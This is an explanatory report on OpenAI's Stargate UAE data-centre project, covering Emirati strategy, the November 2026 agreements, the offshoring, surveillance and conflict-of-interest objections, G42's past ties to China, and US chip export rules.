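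That figure probably understates how much oil still matters, since oil income built up the state funds that are now investing in AI. But the strategy doesn't require the UAE to have already stopped relying on oil. In Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*, Mansoor Al Mansoori, the chief executive of G42 International, said the aim was to "export intelligence responsibly as we have long exported energy". The UAE would use its own electricity to run AI models and sell the output abroad.

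A second aim is "sovereign AI", which The Decoder defines as national AI infrastructure that the state controls and adapts to local needs. Stargate UAE provides only part of this. An Emirati company is building the site on Emirati land, so the government can require that sensitive data never leave the country. But the chips and the most capable models are American, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. When OpenAI promised to help governments build "sovereign AI capability", it added "in coordination with the U.S. government", which is hard to reconcile with state control.

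The UAE has tried to gain more control over the models as well. In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. OpenAI would adjust the existing model's behaviour with further training, because retraining it from scratch would cost too much. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

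Agreeing to that would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of democratic AI. But OpenAI planned to keep the global version available in the UAE and to tell users when Emirati law restricted an answer.

The third aim is a lasting tie to Washington. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI, critical minerals and supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In July the US moved the UAE into a more trusted category for export controls. The UAE Embassy presents both as proof that the country has become a close technology partner.

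Some doubt that the UAE is "all in". Fast Company (2025) argued that the Gulf monarchies were unlikely to commit fully to the US, because so many of the goods behind their AI plans come from China and their Chinese imports have nearly tripled since 2010. Al Otaiba was also speaking to an American audience whose goodwill his government needs. The two views are compatible if he meant only advanced AI technology, where the UAE seems to have sided with the US, and not ordinary trade, where it hasn't.

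### The promise to "enable ChatGPT nationwide"

Ordinary residents were more likely to notice OpenAI's promise to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" than any other part of the deal. OpenAI didn't explain what this would change. People in the UAE could already use both the free and paid versions of ChatGPT.

Like Axios, several outlets made the promise sound more generous than it was. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT would be free in the country, and 10 Play's *UAE Makes ChatGPT Plus Subscription Free For All Residents* presented free Plus subscriptions as settled. Khaleej Times (2025) found that these reports cited no source and concluded that they probably rested on that one line in OpenAI's notice.

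The early stories about free ChatGPT Plus in the UAE may have described a proposal as though it were a decision. On 27 May, *OpenAI and UAE in talks for free ChatGPT Plus for all* (Combs, 2025) cited a person familiar with the country's AI strategy, who said the two sides were negotiating over free Plus but had not reached a deal. OpenAI declined to comment. The next day, *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (Emirates 24/7, 2025), drawing on the newspaper Al Bayan, reported that the agreement did not include free subscriptions.

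The price alone makes a quick decision unlikely. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, and Combs put the number of people who might benefit at more than 10 million. At full price, that comes to more than $2.4 billion a year. OpenAI would surely have given a discount, but the UAE would still have paid for many people who would never use it.

In May 2026 Malta, a much smaller country than the UAE, began offering its citizens a free year of ChatGPT Plus if they complete a University of Malta course on AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* gives the number of people eligible as about 575,000. Their subscriptions would cost at most $138 million at the usual price. OpenAI called the arrangement a world first, so the UAE almost certainly did not already have the same thing.

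The UAE has received access through particular institutions. It belongs to OpenAI's education programme, which offers school systems ChatGPT and training for teachers, and the government and state companies have made their own agreements. These arrangements may be all that "nationwide" ever meant.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, and OpenAI signed four agreements with Emirati organisations. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describes the agreements in the most detail.

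- **ADNOC**, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) across its business. It will begin with plans for developing oil fields, which it expects to prepare in hours instead of months, and with a system that estimates the value of each barrel while it is still underground.
- **The Abu Dhabi government** will translate some of its rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials keep the final decision, and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it.
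- **Mubadala**, a state investment fund, will use AI to look for investments and assess their risks.
- **Inception42**, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to help OpenAI sell its technology to government bodies, large companies and schools in the UAE.

ADNOC provides the strongest evidence of real use. It had already given ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to more than 40,000 employees, and Gulf News reports that over 97% of them had adopted it.

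ADNOC was already a keen user of AI before OpenAI arrived. It introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant in November 2023 and trained more than 40,000 employees in AI, with usage above 90%, according to WAM's *ADNOC, Masdar, XRG, Microsoft to advance AI for energy, energy for AI* (2025). OpenAI has gained a large customer, but the data-centre deal did not create ADNOC's interest in AI. ADNOC is also the best example so far of the strategy of moving beyond oil, which is a little awkward because it is an oil company trying to get more value from each barrel.

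The government project is at a much earlier stage. Abu Dhabi wants to have the world's first "AI-native" government. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that only one pilot exists, for food imports, and that Abu Dhabi has not announced how many other services will follow.

The ADNOC and government systems will both run on computers inside the UAE, which supports the argument that some customers want their data processed at home. But two such systems don't show that the country needs a gigawatt of capacity to do that. Gulf News gives the chips' location only as "UAE data centres", which could mean Stargate UAE or one of the smaller sites that G42 already had. An oil company's planning tools and a food-import pilot would probably need only a small part of the first 200 MW. OpenAI would need customers abroad or work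 of its own to fill the rest.

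## The case against building in Abu Dhabi

The first people to object to the deal were officials in the Trump administration, who told reporters in the week of the president's visit to Abu Dhabi that the US was sending its AI capacity abroad. Other critics objected to putting so much computing power in a country with an unelected government. The most heated dispute since then has been about Emirati money in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family part-owns.

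### Moving American AI abroad

The officials called the plan "offshoring". According to a Bloomberg report in Energy Connects, they worried about the strategic effects of moving American AI capabilities overseas. Semafor's *OpenAI plans massive UAE data center project* (2025) adds that some thought there were too few guarantees that China would be kept away from the chips.

A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, order it to close, or take it over in an emergency. Washington gives up most of these powers over a site in Abu Dhabi and can't easily bring the chips home once they are installed. The timing also looked bad. OpenAI had told the Biden administration that America needed data centres of up to 5 GW, and then joined a campus of that size in the Gulf when its first American Stargate site was planned at only 1.2 GW.

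Supporters replied that the campus would mostly serve American companies. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and the other big American cloud companies to get the chips first, which would ease the shortage of computing power in the United States. The Emiratis also promised to match the investment with an equal one in the United States, partly to address the same worry.

OpenAI's plans since then make the objection look weaker. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, the company said in April 2026 that it had secured 10 GW of US capacity, a target it had set for 2029. It had signed contracts for 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days. In August it leased the Ohio campus, which has room for 8 GW of computing. If the two figures don't overlap, OpenAI has 18 GW planned in the US, and Stargate UAE is about 5% of the combined US and UAE total. Even the whole 5 GW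 campus, most of which would go to other companies, is little more than a quarter of what OpenAI plans in the US.

Much of that American capacity is planned but not yet built. According to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*, all the servers running OpenAI's services totalled 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Most of these were probably in the US, since Abu Dhabi was to be the company's first large project abroad. The first 800 MW in Ohio should open in 2028, and SiliconANGLE reports that construction will continue until 2032. In March 2026 the site at Abilene, Texas, had two buildings, with six more due that year, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Epoch AI thought OpenAI still had time to finish its seven American Stargate sites by 2029, but warned about financing and local opposition, including a ban on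 future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio.

Abu Dhabi was further behind. According to Epoch AI, satellite images from August 2026 showed two partly built data centres there and no computers running. Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction in late November. The US will probably stay ahead as both countries build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028, about two and a half times its projection for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

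These totals don't show whether building in Abu Dhabi takes capacity away from the US. That depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* offers some evidence that electricity is. The wait for a grid connection in northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, and OpenAI's partners were building their own power plants to avoid such delays.

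OpenAI also hasn't acted as if it were determined to leave the United States. By April 2026 it had paused its British project because of energy costs and dropped its Norwegian one. It also gave up an expansion at Abilene, but said it would put that capacity elsewhere. The offshoring objection would regain some force if the American sites kept falling behind schedule while Abu Dhabi added capacity.

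### Where G42 keeps its computers

Before the deal, G42 had most of its computing power in the United States. Semafor's *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (2024) reported 21 exaflops there and five in the UAE. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) Most of the American total came from supercomputers that G42 was building with Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker.

That ratio is a poor guide to the present because it dates from October 2024, when American export limits were holding back G42's purchases for the UAE. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) repeated it 17 months later without a new count. G42 has since expanded modestly in the US. Its subsidiary Core42 raised its New York capacity from 18 MW to 60 MW, as The National (2026) reported in June, and took another 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's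 *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

Epoch AI puts the New York site at 72,000 H100-equivalents. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would have 253,000. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is also adding 200 MW in the UAE for Microsoft, which should begin operating before the end of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft and G42 unveil major data centre expansion*. G42 will therefore probably soon have more computing power in its UAE buildings than in its American ones, if it doesn't already. This is unsurprising for an Emirati company, but it means the old figure is no longer much reassurance about offshoring.

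### Computing power for an unelected government

Critics fear that a large data centre in Abu Dhabi would make mass surveillance easier in a country where voters can't remove the people in charge. A government that wanted to listen to all its citizens used to need many people to do it, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press. With AI models, it can transcribe calls, translate messages and pick out people to watch with far fewer staff.

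The UAE's record on surveillance is a reason to worry. A New York Times investigation from September 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*, describes a 2019 scandal over operatives the Emirates had hired to target human-rights activists. The operatives hacked the baby monitor of one activist, Ahmed Mansoor, to spy on his family. The scandal reached Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser. He is perhaps the official with the most use for surveillance, and he also controls the company building the cluster.

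Surveillance doesn't need a gigawatt, however. If a government wanted a language model to read 20,000 words a day for each of 10 million residents, the model would have to read 200 billion words a day. A small model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does very roughly 20 billion calculations per word, so the job would take about 4 × 10²¹ calculations a day. An H100 chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed it does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a little over 100 chips would be enough. Even a model that needed a hundred times as much computation would use less than 5% of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi.

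The estimate is crude, but the margin is wide enough to show that the UAE doesn't need Stargate to read its residents' messages. G42's five exaflops in 2024 were already equivalent to several thousand H100s, if it was counting the same kind of calculation. Cancelling the project would therefore do little to prevent AI surveillance. Surveillance would also take so little computing that a customer could hide it in a large cluster unless OpenAI and Oracle check what their customers run.

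Scale matters more for military uses. Training a leading model can occupy a whole data centre, and so can running huge numbers of AI agents to search other countries' software for weaknesses. The UAE's foreign policy is also controversial. Five senior Democratic senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Trump administration approved $1.4 billion of arms sales to the UAE in May 2025 despite lawmakers' concerns about abuses in Sudan. Some in Congress accuse the UAE of arming one side in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. This does not show that the UAE would use the cluster for war, and American companies would operate it.

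The Emirati government could also gain influence over OpenAI without running any programs at the site. It controls the land, electricity and permits, so a threat to close the site would be more effective the more OpenAI depended on it. Losing 5% of its planned capacity would be expensive but bearable for OpenAI, though Abu Dhabi's share could be higher for a few years while the American sites are unfinished.

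OpenAI's answer relies heavily on the US government's involvement. Its notice described the project as "developed in close coordination with the U.S. government", a line that ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* also quotes. This addresses worries about China better than worries about Emirati residents, because the US government has a strong interest in where the chips go but may have little in what the Abu Dhabi police do with them.

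OpenAI's definition of democratic AI does address residents, since it includes the principle that governments shouldn't use AI to amass control. Whether OpenAI could enforce this principle in Abu Dhabi depends on the contracts. Chavez found that AI projects in the Gulf vary significantly in how much operational control the Americans keep and in how clear the rules are. The plan for an Emirati version of ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI may come under pressure to bend the principle.

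### Taking Gulf money without building there

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had argued that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly to avoid being overpowered. But in July 2025 he told his staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from the message, which Wired had obtained. Amodei accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

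Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he was comfortable serving customers in the Middle East but still objected to Anthropic building data centres there, and that he warned of a "race to the bottom".

The distinction between taking Emirati money and building data centres in the UAE is reasonable, because a minority investor gets a share of the profits while a host government has physical power over the machines. But investment can bring influence too, since a company that hopes to raise more money from a fund has a reason not to annoy the fund's owners. The Emirati fund MGX now holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies differ much more over data centres than over accepting Emirati investment.

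Most other large American AI companies were closer to OpenAI's position. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were all discussing renting capacity on the campus in September 2025, though none had signed. It would therefore be unfair to single out OpenAI. If they all went ahead, though, the critics' concern about offshoring would apply to much more than one gigawatt.

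### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

The conflict-of-interest objection is about the officials who agreed to send the chips. The investigations do not accuse OpenAI of taking part, but its cluster depends on those officials' decision.

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became his Middle East envoy. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants, who also held top positions at G42, signed a contract for a company he backed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. A World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed the sale to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*.

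The main evidence of who received the money is the Journal's report, which relied on documents and unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg News' summary, *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), $187 million of a first instalment of $250 million was directed to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was set to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs.

The price valued World Liberty at about $1 billion when its only product was a cryptocurrency token. Weiss reports that investors spent $550 million on that token, so the valuation wasn't absurd by the standards of the industry, but it was still high for a new company.

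In a separate deal, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. It paid in USD1, World Liberty's "stablecoin", a digital token with a fixed price of one dollar. The Trumps did not receive the $2 billion. The issuer of a stablecoin earns interest on the dollars it receives for the tokens until someone cashes them in. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

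Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 shows that his companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty and shared it with family members, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), which cites Reuters. More than $250 million of it came from selling interests in the business, and that portion probably includes Emirati money.

| Date | World Liberty | Chips for the UAE |
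|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants sign the contract for a 49% stake | Biden-era limits still apply |
| March 2025 | The company announces USD1 | Sheikh Tahnoon visits Washington to ask for more chips |
| April 2025 | | Trump dismisses an official who wanted tighter limits |
| May 2025 | The company announces MGX's $2 billion transaction | Two weeks later, Trump announces the AI deal in Abu Dhabi |
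| November 2025 | | The US clears the equivalent of 35,000 chips for G42 |

### Were the payments and the chips connected?

The fullest account of the chip talks is a New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes and based on interviews with more than 75 people. The investigation found that the administration was divided. David Feith, a senior official at the National Security Council, wanted to restrict foreign access to the best chips for at least a year. Trump fired him and five colleagues in early April after meeting with the activist Laura Loomer, who said her opposition to Feith had nothing to do with chips.

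David Sacks then became a key figure in the talks. In early May a new proposal raised the UAE's allowance from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. Several senior officials tried to block it or to get firmer promises about China first. Sacks replied that further demands could prevent a deal and that the security terms could come later. Two people told the reporters that Witkoff had pressed for an agreement before the president's trip.

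Both men had ties to the people on the other side of the talks. Witkoff's family had a stake in World Liberty, and he was still selling his own interest months after the deal. Fiacc Larkin was an executive at G42 while also working for World Liberty. An Abu Dhabi state fund was an early investor in Sacks's venture capital firm, Craft, though Craft called the fund's share tiny. The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver. It said officials had briefed Witkoff on the chips but that he "did not participate". Federal ethics rules bar officials from taking part in matters that could benefit their families.

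The reporters found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The case for an exchange is circumstantial. The deals came close together and involved some of the same people, and the parties kept the sale of the stake secret for a year.

There are also reasons to doubt that officials explicitly traded the chips for Emirati investment. Sacks had a policy argument for selling them, and some former Biden officials agreed with much of it. The Emiratis also didn't get everything they wanted. They had asked for American support for a TSMC chip factory in the UAE, but the final deal left it out, and approval for G42's own chips took another six months. Emirati investment may still have made officials friendlier in general, without an explicit trade.

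The objection holds without proof of a bribe. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who runs a nonprofit that advises the government on AI, told the Times that presidents should make national security decisions in the American interest and not for the commercial benefit of those involved. Even if selling the chips was the right policy, the payments make it hard for anyone outside the White House to be confident that the administration chose it on its merits.

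Those involved reject the accusation. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link to chip policy "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company made the deal because it believed this was the best choice. The White House says there is no conflict because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust, although the Times points out that he still benefits from it. MGX says it compared several stablecoins and chose USD1 for business reasons.

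### Congress and the courts

Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren called the sale "corruption, plain and simple", according to The Pulse of NH's *White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment*. She and fellow Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin had already asked inspectors general to investigate after the Times story, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*.

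In June 2026 Warren and four other senior Democrats wrote to the chairmen of their committees to demand hearings at which officials would explain under oath what they had known about the payments, and when. The senators also mentioned MGX's purchase of a stake in TikTok's American business at what they considered a bargain price. The Democrats could not call hearings without the chairmen, who were all Republicans. On 25 November James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was still arguing that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more.

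A court case might bring out documents sooner. On 22 October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He argues that the two Emirati deals broke the US Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which forbids federal officials to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it neither started nor authorised the case.

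### Two objections about security

Critics also argue that China could obtain or use the chips through the UAE, and that Iran could attack the site. These are largely questions of fact, unlike the arguments about democracy and conflicts of interest. The danger of attack became much harder to dismiss in 2026, when Iran struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. After those strikes, Phenomenal World (2026) left open whether the Gulf states' alliance with Washington, with Silicon Valley as the go-between, would bring economic growth or become "an area of acute vulnerability".

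## Can American chips and models be kept secure in the UAE?

Supporters and critics of the Abu Dhabi project agree that it shouldn't help China, but they disagree about whether anyone can prevent that. China could benefit if someone shipped the chips there, if a Chinese customer rented them over the internet, or if a thief copied the files that make up a trained model. These risks require different safeguards, because checking every lorry can stop someone from stealing a server but can't stop a customer in China from using one remotely.

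### Smuggling chips

American prosecutors say AI chips have reached China through other countries before. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, reported the arrest of Greg Lui, a California man accused of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore.

Chips are fairly hard to steal once they are running in a large data centre. The operators would notice a missing 72-chip server because their computing power would drop. Chips are easier to divert in transit, or after a sale to a small buyer that no inspector visits. The UAE is a major trading hub, and Biden officials had singled it out for letting Russia get round American sanctions, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

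The obvious safeguard is to keep checking where the chips are. In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a system that would verify where its American chips are and who physically controls them, and continuously record their authorised use.

### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing time in a foreign data centre over the internet. If the data centre is in the UAE, the chips never leave the country, so counting them would not reveal this use.

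American export rules cover buying chips more clearly than renting them. Under the *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. BIS presented this as a clarification of a requirement from November 2023. But some Chinese AI companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and a source cited by Tom's Hardware put the total at hundreds of thousands of chips. If that is right, the requirement had little effect for two and a half years.

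The UAE rule of July 2026 also applies to hardware deliveries. It requires every "end user" of a chip to have approval, but doesn't specify whether a customer who rents computing time is an end user.

Much therefore depends on whether the operator knows who its customers are and who owns them. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 screens its customers and monitors how much computing they use, which could reveal that one of them is training a model large enough to raise security concerns. Smaller jobs are harder to spot. A customer using 1,000 chips would take up only 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster and could divide its work among several front companies.

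The risk is probably lower in the part of the campus that OpenAI uses for its own models, because few outside customers would rent machines there. G42's own chips are a bigger worry. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that G42's licences were contentious in Washington partly because the company might serve Chinese customers.

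### Copying a model

To answer users' questions from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep a copy of its model's parameters, or weights, there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Stolen weights would be worse than stolen chips in one respect, because OpenAI could never get them back. The thief could run the model on any suitable computers, including ones already in China, and limits on chip exports to the UAE would not prevent that.

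The usual defences are encryption, strict limits on who can reach the files, and controls on what data can leave the building. G42 has some of these. Semafor reports that G42's computers use encryption that meets an American government standard and are physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so that a hacker can't use those systems to reach the servers. The company uses only Western hardware in its Emirati data centres and doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work there.

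G42's February plan is about tracking chips and doesn't mention model files, though its staff screening, access controls and logging would also make the files harder to steal. OpenAI would be mainly responsible for protecting them. It could also limit the damage from a theft by keeping its most advanced models out of Abu Dhabi, but that would make the cluster less useful.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a great partner against Iran didn't show that the UAE could "keep a data center secure". The Wall Street Journal quoted him in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

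### G42's past ties to China

Most American suspicion has centred on G42. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China and went to university in Hawaii. According to The Wire China, a company called Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as its executive director, and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later.

G42 used Huawei equipment and had links to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and to BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In 2023, Biden officials pressed it to cut such ties, Gordon (2023) reported. G42 says it ended its business with Chinese companies that November. By mid-2024 it was also selling its stakes in Chinese companies in exchange for assured access to American technology, according to Fortune (2024).

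The Wall Street Journal later revealed that in 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether Washington could trust G42. He also acted as a go-between, telling the Emiratis what Washington wanted them to change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. *미 CIA, 'AI 패권' 작전…UAE 기업의 '중국 유착 의혹' 비밀조사*, a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that G42 said it had removed $150 million of Huawei equipment and that it agreed to appoint an outside auditor. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding security agreement, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board.

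Some American officials thought G42 was only pretending to break with China. They asked Gannon to look into signs that its staff were still in contact with Chinese state companies. He replied that junior employees might have been acting on their own, and that the contacts didn't prove Xiao had broken his promises.

Gannon's two roles make his judgement harder to rely on. When American intelligence found something that contradicted G42's promises, he hinted at the problem to the company, according to NEWSru.co.il's summary of a *WSJ* report. A company that gets such a hint can end the contact or hide it better, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did. His critics in Washington said he had grown too close to the Emirati leadership. He left the CIA in 2025 and still travels to the UAE to introduce American businesspeople to officials.

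There are also doubts about G42's sale of its Chinese stakes. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, argues that G42 obscured its ties to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. The Bloomberg story it cites identifies that firm as Lunate, also of Abu Dhabi. The transfer would have kept the holdings under Emirati ownership, but owning shares in a Chinese company is very different from giving it chips.

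The most serious accusation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology which China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary. The sources did not establish whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

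The events in that story happened before G42 broke with China, so they are better evidence of why Washington wanted the break than of whether G42 has kept to it. The best evidence that G42 has changed is the removal of the Huawei equipment, which inspectors can check. It is much harder to check whether its staff still pass on information.

### Export rules from 2023 to May 2026

From late 2023, American companies needed licences to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, which Washington put in the same export category as China and Yemen. The Biden administration approved some shipments. For example, it let Microsoft send chips to one of the company's own sites in the UAE, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

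In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips without limit, "countries of concern" could buy none, and those in between, including the UAE, could receive only a limited number.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS stopped enforcing it for most countries, according to the Federal Register. BIS continued to enforce it for the UAE. The withdrawal therefore removed the cap on the UAE's chips, but American companies still needed licences to send them.

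Freifeld reports in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the preliminary agreement that week on 500,000 chips a year was to last until at least 2027 and perhaps until 2030. If 100,000 chips fill about 200 MW, that quota would fill about 1 GW a year, or the 5 GW campus in five years. G42's fifth of the chips would fill about 200 MW a year.

In October 2025, Maccioni reported for Reuters that the campus deal was still not final because of security concerns about the UAE's ties to China. The first licences that month covered only American companies. According to Middle East Eye, some officials wanted to stop G42 from receiving any chips directly.

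The licence G42 itself received in November depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department didn't publish these requirements, and its statement that BIS "is engaging with" the companies about them suggests it had not settled all the details. The UAE says the first American chips for the campus arrived in May 2026.

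### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS published a new rule for the UAE on 14 July 2026, effective 10 July. The rule removed the UAE from two categories of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and placed it in Country Group A:5, the category for some of Washington's closest partners. Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only member of A:5 that doesn't belong to any of the international export-control regimes.

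Under the existing regulations, the UAE's move to A:5 would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS had been enforcing it only for certain categories of country and the UAE was leaving the one that applied to it. BIS therefore kept the requirement by naming the UAE specifically, and exempted a list of approved entities. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains that everyone else there still needs a licence.

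| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Some other sensitive goods without a licence? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

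The approval covers a shipment only if every final recipient and end user is on the list, so OpenAI can't import chips and pass them to an unapproved Emirati company. The law firm Steptoe notes that separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

The rule sets no annual quota and doesn't include the 500,000 figure, though the government called it consistent with the May 2025 agreement. Approved companies are now limited mainly by how many chips Nvidia can supply and how many they can afford.

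This puts OpenAI in a stronger position than G42. Like Oracle, OpenAI can keep importing chips and some data centre equipment, such as thermal cameras, after April 2027. That may not be enough for Stargate UAE if G42 turns out to own or use the chips, because G42's approval would then also have to be valid for any new shipment.

### Must G42 become an American company?

If G42 and Core42 don't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to BIS to keep their approval. The rule doesn't define the phrase, and export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen a requirement like it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state. It might instead have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board.

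Under a note in the list, G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note has no exception for companies that have become American, so the two companies may need BIS to act in either case.

The Wall Street Journal's sources say Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, but G42 hasn't confirmed this. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep the approval than to restructure the company for it. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), she predicts that the "gray area" will last as long as Washington sees a commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

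American ownership would improve security in one way, because American courts could order G42 to hand over records kept in Abu Dhabi. But G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of foreign law, and Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that offer.

Expiry would stop new licence-free deliveries, but nothing in the rule would make G42 return the chips it already had.

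### Who checks the safeguards?

OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, which gives Washington two American companies that it can question and punish. The two companies can refuse suspicious customers and watch for unusual activity. The main protection for the rest of G42's computers is its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security measures that G42 says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments.

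G42 also plans to use cryptography to track how customers use its chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the monitoring system could be "unprecedented" and give American policymakers confidence that nobody could divert the chips or gain improper access to them, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. In February, however, much of the system was still only planned.

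In their report, Senate Democrats object that G42 would be setting the standards for its own access to chips. This is a fair concern about any system in which the inspected company produces the evidence, though it would matter less if outsiders could check the records against the actual machines. The outside auditor might do this, and G42 also gave the American side the right to check its data centres and staff, according to NEWSru.co.il. No audit results have been published to show how well this works.

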